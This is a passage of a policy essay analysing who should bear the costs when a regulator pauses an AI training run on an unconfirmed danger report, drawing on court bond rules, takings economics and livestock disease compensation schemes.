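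A regime could avoid relying on that proof by combining the fund with a bond. If a commercial rival had to put up $20 million before reporting a competitor, the bond would pay the first $20 million of the loss and the fund would pay the remaining $52 million. Employees and other requesters with nothing to gain would post no bond, and the fund would cover the whole loss from their mistakes. If rivals had requested all five of the unconfirmed pauses in a year, their bonds would cut the fund's bill from $360 million to $260 million. But if the regime acted on a report from a rival that had refused to post the bond, and the pause was not confirmed, the fund would have to pay the whole loss.

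## Does making requesters pay stop frivolous alarms or silence real ones?

Making requesters pay can do both. A charge large enough to stop a rival from sending a baseless report will also stop many honest people from reporting a danger they think possible but can't prove. A regime can reduce this problem by charging only requesters who lied or had no reasonable basis, if its reviewers can tell them apart from people who made an honest mistake. There is little evidence on how strongly a charge deters honest requesters. In March 2025 the US government began demanding large bonds from people who sue it, but in the first weeks judges required small bonds or none, and nobody appears to have counted the lawsuits that the threat alone prevented.

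### When a request is worth making

Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a pause averts if it is, and *L* the developer's net loss if it is not. Written with these letters, the earlier rule for halting a run (where *L* stood for the harm) says that society gains from a pause when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

In the standard example, *L* is $72 million. If *H* is $7.2 billion, a hundred times as much, a pause is worth ordering once *p* passes 72 ÷ (7,200 + 72), or about 1 per cent.

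The requester weighs smaller amounts. It gains only a share of the averted harm, *s*, and pays whatever share of the developer's loss the compensation rule sets, *λ* (the Greek letter lambda). If it considers only its own interests, it asks for a pause when:

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *λ* × *L*

Suppose *s* is 1 per cent, so the requester gains $72 million if the pause averts a real danger. If it must pay the developer's whole loss, also $72 million, when the danger is not confirmed, it will request a pause only if *p* is above 50 per cent. It would stay silent about a danger it thought 40 per cent likely, even though a pause would avert an expected $2.9 billion of harm at an expected cost to the developer of $43 million.

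The two thresholds match when *λ* equals *s*, because the two shares then cancel out. A requester that receives 1 per cent of the benefit should pay 1 per cent of the loss, or $720,000 in this example. It would then request a pause once *p* passed about 1 per cent, which is also the best threshold for society. The regime could apply this rule without estimating either the harm or the loss in advance. But the developer would still have lost $72 million, so either a fund or the developer would have to bear the other $71.3 million.

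The model assumes that the requester knows *p*, that the regime grants every request, and that the requester treats a small chance of a huge bill the same as a certain small bill. People fear ruin, so a large charge would deter them more than the formula predicts. But if the regime rejected weak reports, requesters would pay less often and the charge would deter them less.

The model also leaves out conscience. A $7.2 billion benefit shared equally among eight billion people is worth 90 cents each, so nobody reports a dangerous AI model for their own share. Employees who do report one care about other people or about their professional duties. If they give weight to only part of the public benefit, even a modest charge can outweigh that part.

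### A rival that gains either way

Now suppose that a rival laboratory would gain $20 million from the pause whatever the review found, perhaps by winning customers while the developer's training was paused. If the rival knows that its report is baseless, *p* is zero, and the charge must exceed $20 million to deter it. That requires *λ* to be above about 28 per cent. The table shows how different rates would affect this rival and an honest requester with a 1 per cent stake.

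| Share of the loss the requester pays | Honest requester asks if the danger is more likely than | Rival's result from a baseless request |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | gains $20 million |
| 1% | 1% | gains $19.3 million |
| 28% | 22% | loses $0.2 million |
| 100% | 50% | loses $52 million |

No single rate both deters the rival and keeps the honest requester willing to raise the alarm. At 28 per cent, the honest requester would stay silent about a danger it thought 20 per cent likely. At 1 per cent, it would raise the alarm, but the rival would pay only $720,000 for a $20 million advantage.

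A regime could charge rivals more than other requesters. The higher rate would not deter this rival from reporting real evidence, because its $20 million gain would nearly cover the charge. If its report was baseless, the $20 million bond from earlier examples would only cancel out that gain, so the bond would have to be slightly larger to deter it. But setting the bond would require knowing what the rival stood to gain, which could exceed the developer's entire loss.

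Charging by type of requester also invites evasion, since a laboratory could avoid the higher rate by passing its report to a friendly government or an employee. A requester can have mixed motives too. Amazon, which one commentator named as the source of the report behind the June 2026 directive, both sells computing power to Anthropic and builds competing models.

A regime could instead keep the charge high and reward requesters whose alarms reviewers confirmed. A reward helps people with good evidence most, because they expect to be right more often. With the 28 per cent charge in place, a reward of about $9 million would persuade the honest requester to report a danger it thought 20 per cent likely. For a danger it thought 1 per cent likely, the reward would have to be about $1.9 billion. Rewards therefore can't make a high charge workable if the regime is meant to encourage reports of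 unlikely disasters.

### Paying only for fault

A fault-based rule looks at what the requester did instead of what it stood to gain. Suppose a requester must pay the developer's full $72 million loss, but only if a tribunal finds that it lied or had no reasonable basis for its report. The rival then gives up its scheme if its chance of being caught is more than 28 per cent, because the expected payment exceeds its $20 million gain. The honest requester still reports a 1 per cent danger if its chance of being wrongly blamed is below about 1 per cent.

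The tribunal therefore has to be about 28 times as likely to punish a liar as an honest requester. A larger penalty doesn't change that ratio. If the penalty were ten times the loss, the tribunal would need to catch only 2.8 per cent of liars, but it could wrongly blame only one honest requester in a thousand. A no-fault rule does much worse by this measure, because it charges liars and honest requesters alike whenever the pause is unconfirmed.

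That level of accuracy would be hard to reach, and the tribunal would probably make more mistakes if it also punished carelessness. Suppose it wrongly blamed one honest requester in twenty. If it charged them the full loss, honest requesters would stop reporting dangers they thought less than about 5 per cent likely. If it charged a tenth of the loss for carelessness, they would still report a 1 per cent danger at the same error rate. This is an argument for charging the full loss only for deliberate lies and a much smaller sum for careless reports.

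### Penalties tied to the margin of defeat

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary lawsuits. Under the American rule each side pays its own lawyers, while under the British rule the loser also pays the winner's. Bebchuk and Chang argued in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* (1996) that neither rule leads plaintiffs to bring the right cases when they cannot predict the outcome with certainty. If litigation is cheap compared with the amount at stake, they may bring frivolous suits, and if it is expensive, they may drop good ones.

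Bebchuk and Chang therefore examined rules under which the payment also depends on how strong the winner's case looked at the end. A plaintiff who lost badly would pay the other side's fees, but one who lost narrowly would not. Weak cases tend to lose by wider margins, so the penalty would fall mostly on plaintiffs who should have known their cases were weak. They linked the idea to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets American judges punish parties and lawyers who file baseless claims.

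The idea works badly here if reviewers measure the margin at the end of the review. Most honest reports of a 1 per cent danger will go unconfirmed, and reviewers will often find no trace of the danger. In the earlier hypothetical, reviewers repeated the test four hundred times and found nothing, so the rival lost by the widest possible margin even though its report was honest and worth investigating.

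Suppose reviewers find no trace after 95 per cent of invented alarms and 70 per cent of honest but mistaken ones. A penalty based on that result would fall on liars only 1.4 times as often as on honest requesters, far below the 28 times that the example requires.

Bebchuk and Chang's approach works better if reviewers compare the requester's claims with the evidence it had when it reported. A laboratory that found tampering in three of forty trials, and said so, would pay nothing. A laboratory that had the same result but said the model "usually" tampered would have exaggerated, and one that invented the trials would face the full penalty. Reviewers could make this comparison only if the requester had to hand over its original logs and test software.

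### Why American judges waive bonds

American judges have faced the same trade-off for decades when people sue the government. Despite Rule 65(c), many judges set the bond at zero or a token amount if the plaintiff is poor or sues in the public interest. *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* (Overley, 2025) describes a 1968 case in which the federal housing department sought a $20 million bond from a residents' association. Judge Ralph Body refused, writing that it would "effectively prevent judicial review" of the department's decisions.

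Courts set bonds unevenly. In 2010 an appeals court upheld a $10,000 bond against a nonprofit group that was trying to stop logging in a national forest, and rejected the idea that nonprofits should be exempt. Overley also cites a 1995 study of two groups of retirees who had sued over cuts to their benefits, where one judge set a $250 bond and another set a $7 million bond.

In *Preserving Preliminary Relief*, Robertson (2026) defends low bonds in constitutional cases against the government. Robertson argues that the public is harmed when a judge wrongly delays a lawful policy, but also when officials carry out an unlawful one. The government can spread its costs across all taxpayers, while the plaintiff would have to cover the whole bond. Robertson suggests that plaintiffs who must post security should pay only a proportional share of the government's costs, which is close to the rule that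 *λ* should equal *s*. Robertson also thinks that a few thousand dollars can discourage meritless applications without shutting plaintiffs out of court.

Robertson's argument applies only partly, because a halted developer is a private company that cannot tax anyone to cover the rest of its loss.

Some judges have excused plaintiffs from posting a bond because they would probably win. In a 2025 case that Robertson describes, over federal money for gender-affirming medical care, a Maryland judge required no bond on the grounds that this made the government unlikely to suffer any harm. Robertson points out that this reasoning would eliminate almost every bond, since judges rarely grant injunctions to people who will probably lose. A regime that halted training on a 1 per cent suspicion could not excuse requesters for this reason, because they would probably be wrong.

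Other judges scale the bond to what the plaintiff can pay. In *Boynes v. Limetree Bay Ventures*, a refinery on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, had sprayed oil onto homes in 2021 and contaminated residents' water tanks. A judge ordered the company to keep supplying bottled water to people who could not afford it, and set a $50,000 bond, which the judge called minimal compared with the cost of the water. The Third Circuit upheld the bond in 2024. According to *Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* (2026), the appeals court wanted bonds both to compensate the restrained party and to make plaintiffs "think carefully" before seeking an injunction. A judge may set a bond below the restrained party's full loss after finding that the plaintiffs cannot pay more and weighing the hardship on each side.

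Critics regard all this as judges ignoring the rule. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued in a letter to the attorney general that judges can choose the amount of security but not whether to require it, and that they wrongly invented a public-interest exception in the 1960s (Grassley, 2025). A plaintiff who cannot post a bond can still sue and win at trial. But if a requester who could not post a bond were denied a training pause, the run would continue until the review ended, which may be too late if the danger is real.

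### The White House memorandum of March 2025

On 6 March 2025 President Trump set out to end these waivers. In a memorandum titled *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)*, he directed agencies to request security equal to the government's full potential costs whenever a plaintiff sought an injunction that would cost the government money. Agencies could make exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances, and had to argue that a plaintiff who did not post the security should lose the injunction. Trump also accused activist organisations of bringing "meritless suits" for fundraising and political show.

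Some supporters of bond requirements hoped to stop more than meritless suits. Daniel Huff, a White House legal adviser in Trump's first term, said in a video released in August 2024 that activists could not post a $100 million bond. He predicted that if the Justice Department demanded bonds, "all this liberal litigation would grind to a halt". A bond with that effect would stop strong cases as well as weak ones.

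By 31 March, Overley had found nearly 20 bond requests in about 140 lawsuits against the new administration. Just before the memorandum, the government had asked for $32 million in a dispute over legal help for immigrants. In a case about Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a US-funded broadcaster, it asked for $7.5 million. In a case about refugee admissions, it mentioned the nearly $4 billion that Congress set aside for refugees and suggested that a narrower injunction would mean a smaller bond.

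The judges required almost no security. Judge Jamal Whitehead required none in the refugee case, because his order only made the government spend money that Congress had already approved. Judge James Bredar set $100 for each of the 19 states that challenged the dismissal of government workers, or $1,900 in total. He thought the government's possible costs were too complex to calculate quickly, and that a bond covering them would be prohibitive for the states anyway. Another judge set the bond at zero in a case where the government had not asked for one.

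The memorandum changed little in *American Association of Colleges for Teacher Education v. McMahon* (2025), heard in the federal district court in Maryland. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not object when the plaintiffs, who had lost teacher-training grants, asked to post no bond. The government then cited the memorandum and demanded security for its full potential costs. Judge Julie Rubin set a nominal bond and, on 21 March, refused to reconsider it, saying that the government had offered no substantive legal argument.

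The Justice Department kept requesting bonds. In May 2025 a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote in the Daily Journal article *Silencing civil rights with a price tag* that the department had done so in nearly every suit the national ACLU had brought against the federal government that year. But Robertson concluded in January 2026 that judges had refused bonds in most cases against the government.

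### What anyone has measured

The amounts the government requested and the amounts judges set are on record, at least for the first weeks, but there is no record of how they affected people deciding whether to sue. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a plaintiff dropping a suit over one of these demands, though a systematic search of court files might find one. That search would still miss people who decided not to file.

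Both sides have made claims about deterrence without data. The White House said that enforcing the rule deters frivolous suits, and Grassley agreed. A lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The Dispatch that plaintiffs might be justified in feeling "just a little uncertain" (*Trump Memo on Civil Procedure Rules Spawns Confusion and Misinformation*). Hill and Westrum (2025), civil rights lawyers who represent plaintiffs, expected the memorandum to have a negligible effect because judges would still set the bond amounts (*To Bond, or Not to Bond?*).

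The early rulings support Hill and Westrum's prediction, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if judges enforced large bonds, because few plaintiffs faced one. Comparing lawsuits before and after the March 2025 memorandum would not settle the question either. On 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* limited injunctions to what the parties to each case need for complete relief (Congressional Research Service, *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA*, 2026). Plaintiffs who stopped asking for broad injunctions afterwards may have been responding to that ruling instead of the memorandum. The administration's unusual number of contested policies also raised the number of suits.

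A better study would compare parts of the country where appeals courts almost always require a bond with parts where judges freely waive it. Researchers could count how many plaintiffs requested injunctions, how many withdrew after the judge set a bond, and how many eventually won. If bonds mainly removed weak cases, the share of winners should rise while the number of winners held steady. If the number of winners fell, bonds would be deterring good claims too. Even a clear result would apply only loosely to AI, because plaintiffs sue to protect their own rights or money, while an employee who reports a dangerous model usually gains nothing.

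### Requesters who cannot pay

An individual may be unable to pay a charge even when it is small compared with the developer's loss. The ACLU lawyer described a case in which members of the Hmong minority challenged water rules in Siskiyou County, California. The county said an injunction would cost it $20 million. The judge set the bond at $56,300, or 0.28 per cent of that, but the plaintiff was an elderly person on a limited income. Robertson quotes a 1974 article that put bond premiums at about $20 a year per $1,000, and at that rate this bond would cost roughly $1,100 a year.

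An AI company's employee would be in a worse position. In the standard example, an employee with $100,000 in savings would lose all of it and cover only 0.14 per cent of the loss. Making employees pay would bring developers almost nothing, and it would frighten employees into keeping quiet. Because employees see test results before anyone outside does, the regime would lose some of its best information. It would make more sense to exempt employees from paying for honest mistakes and to protect them from dismissal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees from dismissal if they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

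Outside evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, are harder to exempt completely. An evaluator that never pays for a false alarm may neglect to check its own software. Suppose a $50,000 check would have caught the bug in the hypothetical case, which cost the developer about $118 million over seven weeks, at $2.4 million a day. An evaluator liable for that much would either go bankrupt or stop reporting anything it could not prove. The regime could instead require a second laboratory to repeat the test during the first three days of a pause. If the repeat test showed that the alarm was false, the developer would lose about $7 million. The regime should also forbid contracts that make evaluators compensate developers for honest reports, because a developer could demand such a clause in return for access to its model.

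Small states have the same problem for a different reason. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so its equal share of a $7.2 billion benefit would be $360,000. If it had to pay the full $72 million after an unconfirmed pause, it would have to be 99.5 per cent sure of the danger before a request was in its interest. Tuvalu, whose economy produces around $60 million a year, could not pay it. If *λ* equals *s*, Iceland would pay $3,600, which would hardly be worth collecting. A large state might persuade a small one to make the request on its behalf, so the exemption should not cover a government that acts for someone else.

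### Sanctions other than money

Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money and companies rich enough to treat a fine as a business expense. Under American federal law, knowingly making a materially false statement to the government carries up to five years in prison. A similar offence in an AI agreement would deter even an employee with no assets from inventing test results. But prosecutors would have to prove a deliberate lie, because the threat of prosecution for an honest mistake would frighten honest people more than any bond would.

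Rule 11 is a milder model. Before a judge considers one side's request for sanctions, the other side normally has 21 days to withdraw the disputed claim. Judges can also order sanctions that don't involve money, and no sanction may go beyond what is needed to deter similar conduct. A pause regime could likewise let a requester correct its report without penalty. If the rival in the hypothetical case had found its bug after one week and admitted it, the developer would have lost about $17 million instead of $118 million. A rival that had lied from the start should still pay for that first week. Otherwise it could send a false report, gain a short advantage and withdraw in time to avoid the penalty.

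If a laboratory lied about a competitor, the regime could halt the liar's training for as long as it had halted the competitor's. That would take back much of the lead the liar had gained, which a payment to the developer would not do. Suppose the punitive halt also cost the liar $72 million and the regime caught one liar in three. The expected penalty would be $24 million, more than the $20 million gain. The threat would do little to deter a laboratory with no large run to halt, so the regime would still need the option of a fine.

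The regime could keep accepting reports from a requester that had lied, but refuse to order a pause until an independent laboratory had repeated the requester's tests. The nuclear test-ban treaty would allow such a requester to be suspended instead.

None of these penalties can be imposed on an anonymous source like the caller in the Chilean grape case. An AI regime could let people stay anonymous to the public and the developer while giving their names to a small confidential office, which would reveal them only if a tribunal found a deliberate lie. Some employees would not trust that promise. If someone refused to give their name even to that office, the regime could inspect the run before deciding whether to halt it.

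## Would compensation make developers or regulators less careful?

Compensating a developer in full for an unconfirmed pause would remove much of its reason to avoid one, but a regulator that pays nothing could order pauses without weighing the developer's losses. Economists have studied both effects since the 1980s, mostly in cases where a government might seize or restrict land, and have proposed rules to keep both sides careful. The best practical evidence comes from farming, where payments for diseased livestock affect how many sick animals farmers report. There is little direct evidence that these payments make farmers careless about prevention.

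### Building as if no pause could come

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro found in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that if an owner's conduct does not affect the government's decision to take their land, paying the owner nothing is efficient and paying in full is not. The reason is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, give a simple version of the argument. An owner spends *x* dollars improving land, which is then worth *V*(*x*). The government takes the land with probability *p*, and the improvements are lost. Society does best if the owner keeps spending until

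(1 − *p*) × *V*′(*x*) = 1

where *V*′(*x*) is the value that the last dollar adds. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a taking, the last dollar should add at least $1.25. An owner who expects full compensation receives *V*(*x*) whether or not the government takes the land, so that owner keeps spending until the last dollar adds only $1.

Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on a cluster that suits only one training run. If the run finishes, the cluster brings in $110 million. There is a 20 per cent chance that the regime stops the run for good, in which case the cluster brings in nothing. The expected return is $88 million, so an uncompensated developer would not build it. A developer that expected the regime to pay the lost $110 million would build it, and society would lose $12 million on average.

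Paying a fixed sum would avoid the problem, because extra spending by the developer would not raise the payment. Blume and colleagues found in their 1984 paper that neither full nor zero compensation is generally efficient if owners can influence the government's decision, though many readers took the paper as an argument against all compensation because paying nothing is the simplest fixed sum. AI developers can influence whether a regulator halts their runs, for example by testing their models and documenting the results. A pause also wastes less than a permanent ban, since the cluster is still there when the pause ends.

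### What a safety file is worth

Suppose a developer can keep a safety file, a record of its tests and security measures that answers most of the questions a regulator would ask. Without the file, a run has a 20 per cent chance of an unconfirmed pause. With it, the chance is 5 per cent. At the $72 million net loss in the standard example, the file prevents an average loss of

(20% − 5%) × $72 million = $10.8 million

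A developer that receives no compensation would pay up to $10.8 million for the file, which equals the file's value to society. With full compensation, the file is worth nothing to the developer. If the developer bears 25 per cent of the loss, the file is worth $2.7 million to it. If the file cost $5 million, the developer would keep one without compensation but not if it bore only a quarter of the loss. It would have to bear at least 46 per cent of the loss for the file to be worth keeping.

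The effect would be weaker in practice because "full" compensation would rarely cover every loss. If a pause also cost the developer $20 million by letting rivals get ahead, which no tribunal would award, the file would still be worth $3 million to the developer even if it recovered all $72 million.

Compensation could also exceed the loss. A developer about to abandon a failing run would gain from a pause that paid $72 million, and might even neglect its safety file in the hope of one. A tribunal would have to ask whether the run was still worth finishing.

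Developers could instead buy insurance. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is like other business uncertainty, which society normally leaves to markets. An insurer that could inspect the safety file would charge, before its own costs and profit, about $14.4 million to cover a run without a file and $3.6 million to cover a run with one. The $10.8 million difference would give an insured developer as much reason to keep the file as an uninsured one. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow (1992) argued that government relief is inefficient even if private insurance suffers from moral hazard.

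Kaplow later wrote that people had sometimes misread his 1986 article, partly because they ignored its qualifications and partly because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". In *Takings*, Miceli and Segerson (1998) raise a practical objection. They doubt that private insurance against government takings can develop, because takings are rare, insured owners take less care, and the owners most at risk are the most eager to buy it. Pauses would be rare too, and an insurer would know much less about a model than its developer would.

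The common fund described earlier could set its charges the way an insurer does. A levy on computing rises with the size of a developer's cluster, which would help discourage overbuilding. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, argues that compensation does not distort how much owners invest, because owners who build more also pay more of the tax that finances it. But two developers with clusters of the same size would pay the same levy even if only one kept a safety file. Charging the developer without a file $10.8 million more per run would restore the incentive to keep one, although the fund would need auditors to check the files.

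### An authority that never pays

The opposite worry is that a regulator that pays no compensation may treat a pause as free, because the developer's loss does not appear in its budget. Economists call this fiscal illusion. Suppose the evidence suggests a 0.1 per cent chance that a training run is dangerous, and a pause would avert $7.2 billion of harm if the danger were real, as in the earlier example. The pause would avert an expected $7.2 million of harm and cost the developer an expected $71.9 million. A regulator that ignored the developer's loss would make the bad decision to order it.

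If the authority had to pay the developer's net loss after every unconfirmed pause, it would halt only runs with at least a 1 per cent chance of danger, which is the right threshold in this example. But the developer would then have no reason to keep a safety file. The table shows the trade-off when the authority and the developer share the loss.

| Share of the loss the authority pays | Authority halts a run if the chance of danger exceeds | Value of the safety file to the developer |
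|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $10.8 million |
| 50% | 0.5% | $5.4 million |
| 75% | 0.74% | $2.7 million |
| 100% | 1% | $0 |

Partial compensation is therefore a compromise that leaves both sides somewhat careless. Miceli and Segerson report that the economists Fischel and Shapiro reached the same conclusion in 1989 and regarded partial payment as a second-best solution.

The table assumes that an authority treats money it pays out like any other cost, which is doubtful. Officials do not pay from their own pockets, and if the money came from the general budgets of member states or from a levy on developers, the officials who order pauses might hardly notice it. They would probably worry more about being blamed for a disaster they could have stopped.

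If compensation came from the authority's own budget, officials would notice the cost, but they might then order too few pauses, as Lord Mance warned. If the authority counted only a tenth of the public harm it averted, full compensation would stop it from pausing any training run with less than a 9 per cent chance of danger.

Until 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency had to compensate the owners of pesticides whose use it suspended in an emergency, and three pesticides left the market under that requirement. Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs*, note that nobody knows whether the agency would have suspended more if someone else had paid the compensation.

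### A rule that pays only for bad decisions

Miceli and Segerson (1994), in *Regulatory Takings*, proposed a way round the trade-off. Under their rule, the government pays the owner's full loss if the restriction was inefficient and nothing if it was efficient. Their model assumes that the government knows the benefit of a restriction when it imposes one, whereas an authority that orders a pause knows only the chance of danger. Adapted to pauses, the rule would require payment if

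*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is the reverse of the earlier condition for a worthwhile pause, with *p* judged on the evidence available that day. It amounts to a numerical version of the reasonableness test.

In the standard example, suppose the authority is considering pausing a training run with a 0.1 per cent chance of danger. The pause would avert an expected $7.2 million of harm, but the authority would almost certainly have to pay the developer $72 million, so it lets the run continue. If the chance of danger is 5 per cent, the pause averts an expected $360 million of harm at an expected cost to the developer of $68 million. The authority orders that pause and pays nothing, even if the review later finds no danger.

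The developer can therefore expect the authority to order only justified pauses, for which the developer will receive nothing. The safety file is again worth the full $10.8 million to the developer. If both sides respond as the model predicts, the authority never has to pay, which avoids the tax distortions that Miceli and Segerson count against compensation. However, a careful developer halted on reasonable but mistaken evidence bears its whole loss.

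A tribunal would need three numbers to apply the rule, and *H*, the harm averted, is the hardest to estimate. If *H* is $7.2 billion, the authority owes nothing for a pause ordered at a 5 per cent chance of danger. If *H* is $720 million, the threshold rises to 9 per cent and the authority owes $72 million for the same pause. People who fear human extinction would put *H* so high that almost no pause would require compensation.

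To judge *p*, the tribunal would have to reconstruct what the officials knew on the day of the pause and ignore what the review found later. If it used the review's result instead, the authority would pay for every pause the review did not confirm.

The tribunal should also base *L* on what a sensible developer would have lost. Suppose a developer had not planned other work for its chips, so its net loss was $180 million instead of $72 million. The threshold would rise from 1 per cent to 2.4 per cent, and a pause ordered at a 2 per cent chance of danger would become inefficient because the developer had failed to plan. Miceli and Segerson avoid this by measuring the loss as if the owner had invested efficiently.

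They reply to the complaint about difficult calculations that courts already make similar ones when deciding whether someone took enough care to avoid an accident. Judges in those cases can draw on long experience of roads and machines, and no equivalent exists for half-trained models. But a tribunal need not be precise when a pause's expected benefit is much larger or smaller than its cost. If it awarded compensation for only one in five unjustified pauses, the authority's expected payment for the pause at a 0.1 per cent risk would be about $14 million, still twice the expected benefit. If it wrongly awarded compensation for one in ten justified pauses, the authority would still order the pause at a 5 per cent risk, because the expected payment of $7 million is small beside the $360 million of harm averted.

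Miceli and Segerson also describe a rule that bases compensation on the owner's conduct instead of the government's. The owner receives full compensation if it took every precaution worth its cost, and nothing otherwise. A developer would keep a safety file that costs $5 million, because without one it would face an expected loss of $14.4 million. The authority would then have to compensate careful developers for every unconfirmed pause, which gives it a reason not to order too many.

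This second rule looks easier to apply to AI, because an auditor can check a safety file against a published standard without estimating the cost of a catastrophe. But if the standard requires too much, developers will overspend to meet it. A developer would pay for a $12 million file to avoid an expected loss of $14.4 million, even though the file prevents only $10.8 million of losses. The rule also won't restrain the authority unless officials care about the money.

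### What farmers do when governments pay

Governments often kill infected herds to stop a disease from spreading, and many compensate the owners. Farmers, like AI developers, know more about their own risks than officials do. But livestock payments usually go to owners whose animals are infected, whereas under most AI proposals developers would be paid only if the review did not confirm the danger.

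*Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) models a government that cannot see how much a farmer spends on preventing disease before an outbreak, or whether the herd is infected afterwards unless the farmer reports it. In the model, full compensation removes any reason to prevent disease. Suppose a healthy farm earns $500,000 a year before spending $40,000 on prevention. If the government covers every loss from an infection, a farmer who pays for prevention keeps $460,000, while one who skips it keeps $500,000 even if the herd is infected.

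Low compensation discourages farmers from reporting disease, so a government that uses one payment to encourage both prevention and reporting has to sacrifice one of them. Gramig and colleagues propose using a payment to encourage prevention and a fine to punish farmers who conceal disease. The payment would generally be smaller when officials find much of the herd infected, since that suggests poor prevention. The exception would be extremely contagious diseases, which can spread through a herd even on a careful farm. Belgium and the Netherlands had a simpler version by 1999. They paid nothing for animals that had already died and only part of the value of sick ones, so a farmer lost money by waiting to report.

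The model only predicts behaviour, but Kuchler and Hamm measured it using American payments for scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, between 1952 and 1992. The government at first paid $75 for a registered sheep and $25 for others, and from 1979 it paid two-thirds of the appraised value, up to $300 for a registered sheep. Kuchler and Hamm found that the supply of infected sheep was price elastic, meaning that it changed by a larger percentage than the payment did. In 1993, when the government offered one last payment before ending the payments, there were more than twice as many confirmed cases as in the previous year or in later years.

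More reports could mean that farmers searched harder for sick sheep or that they let more sheep fall ill. Kuchler and Hamm assumed that farmers searched harder, because nobody then understood scrapie's spread well enough to cause it on purpose. The surge in 1993 probably included cases that farmers would otherwise have reported later or not at all. Scrapie payments are therefore good evidence of how compensation affects reporting, but weak evidence of how it affects prevention.

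Surveys also connect payment with reporting. According to *Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs*, 87 per cent of farmers considered it important or very important that the state paid to control scrapie. *Drivers, Risk Factors and Dynamics of African Swine Fever Outbreaks* reports that some pig farmers in southern Tanzania, where the government pays nothing for losses from the disease, refused to report it and threw infected carcasses on community rubbish dumps. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to avian influenza among poultry workers* found that only 4 per cent of the workers surveyed in Nepal said they had notified the authorities about sick or dead birds.

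These surveys are weaker evidence than the American scrapie figures. The Norwegian farmers gave opinions about what mattered, and people may overstate how much a payment matters to them if they want to keep it. Workers in Nepal may also have stayed silent because they were ashamed or did not know whom to tell.

A promise to pay also has to be credible. South African cattle farmers interviewed for *A knowledge, attitude and practices assessment of control measures for bovine tuberculosis* all said they did not trust the government to compensate them for culled animals. In Vietnam, *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* found long delays and changing rules in the payment scheme and recommended rewarding farmers who invest in prevention. A developer that expected to wait years for its money would behave much as if there were no compensation.

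### The developer holds the evidence

Reviewers of a halted training run depend on the developer even more than a vet depends on a farmer, because a vet can test the sheep directly, while only the developer has the complete logs, saved copies of the model and internal test results. A compensation rule could therefore change what reviewers see, and so the outcome of the review.

Without compensation, a developer with a safe model has a strong reason to hand over its logs quickly, because each day of the pause costs it $2.4 million. Full compensation removes that incentive. Suppose reviewers would clear the model within three days of receiving the logs, but the developer takes 27 days to find them. The pause lasts 30 days, and the regime pays $72 million instead of $7.2 million. The regime could avoid this by paying only for the days after the developer had handed over everything the reviewers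 asked for. The developer would then lose $64.8 million by waiting 27 days.

Compensation could also tempt a developer with a dangerous model to hide evidence. If the regime pays only for unconfirmed pauses, a developer that hands over damaging logs receives nothing, while one that hides them may receive $72 million and permission to continue. If reviewers discovered one concealment in ten, the fine would have to exceed $648 million to cancel out the expected gain from the payment, not counting whatever the developer hoped to earn from the model. If they discovered half of all concealments, a fine of $72 million would be enough. A regime could improve its chances of discovering concealment by requiring developers to send copies of their logs to an independent body throughout the run, before anyone has raised an alarm.

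The same problem arises in land regulation. Miceli and Segerson report that owners who expect no compensation have little reason to help officials learn about their property, such as whether an endangered species lives there, and that payment can encourage them to cooperate. They also cite Lueck and Michael's finding that owners were more likely to cut their timber early if it stood near colonies of a protected woodpecker. A developer that feared an uncompensated pause might likewise rush to finish its training run before a regulator began examining it.

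Unlike developers, though, landowners receive payment when a protected species is present, which encourages them to report it. Payment for unconfirmed pauses would go only to developers whose models turned out to be safe, so it would encourage them to share logs that suggest a model is safe, but not logs that suggest it is dangerous. Britain had the same arrangement for sheep that officials slaughtered on suspicion of scrapie. Just Food (2000) listed the rates for that September as £15.81 if tests confirmed the disease and up to £400 if the animal proved healthy, so a farmer who was sure that a sheep had scrapie gained almost nothing by reporting it.

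A regime could learn about real dangers by paying developers to report problems with their own models, or by fining those that stay silent. Suppose reporting a problem leads to a pause that costs the developer $72 million, while staying silent carries a 25 per cent chance that the regime discovers the problem and orders the same pause. Silence costs $18 million on average, so the regime would have to pay at least $54 million to make reporting worthwhile. A $216 million fine for developers caught staying silent would achieve the same result without any payment. Gramig and colleagues recommend fining farmers who conceal disease for a similar reason. Paying would also give the developer less reason to build a safe model.

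A fine for withholding damaging test results works only on developers that have such results. A developer that ran few tests would have none to disclose and might still collect $72 million if the reviewers found nothing. The regime would have to specify which tests a developer must run during training and refuse compensation to any developer that skipped them.

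## How would different compensation rules decide the same cases?

After the same 30-day pause, a developer could recover all of its loss under one compensation rule, half under another and none under a third. The comparison below applies four hypothetical rules to four hypothetical cases. No treaty contains any of these rules in this form, but each combines legal models that courts, treaties or compensation funds already use.

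### The four rules

Under Rule A, nobody compensates the developer. Stevens's ruling on the Lake Tahoe building ban leaves most American developers in roughly this position.

Under Rule B, the requester pays the developer's whole net loss after every unconfirmed pause, however careful the requester's report was. Thompson applied the same outcome test to Nintendo's injunction bond, but Rule B has no bond to limit what the requester owes.

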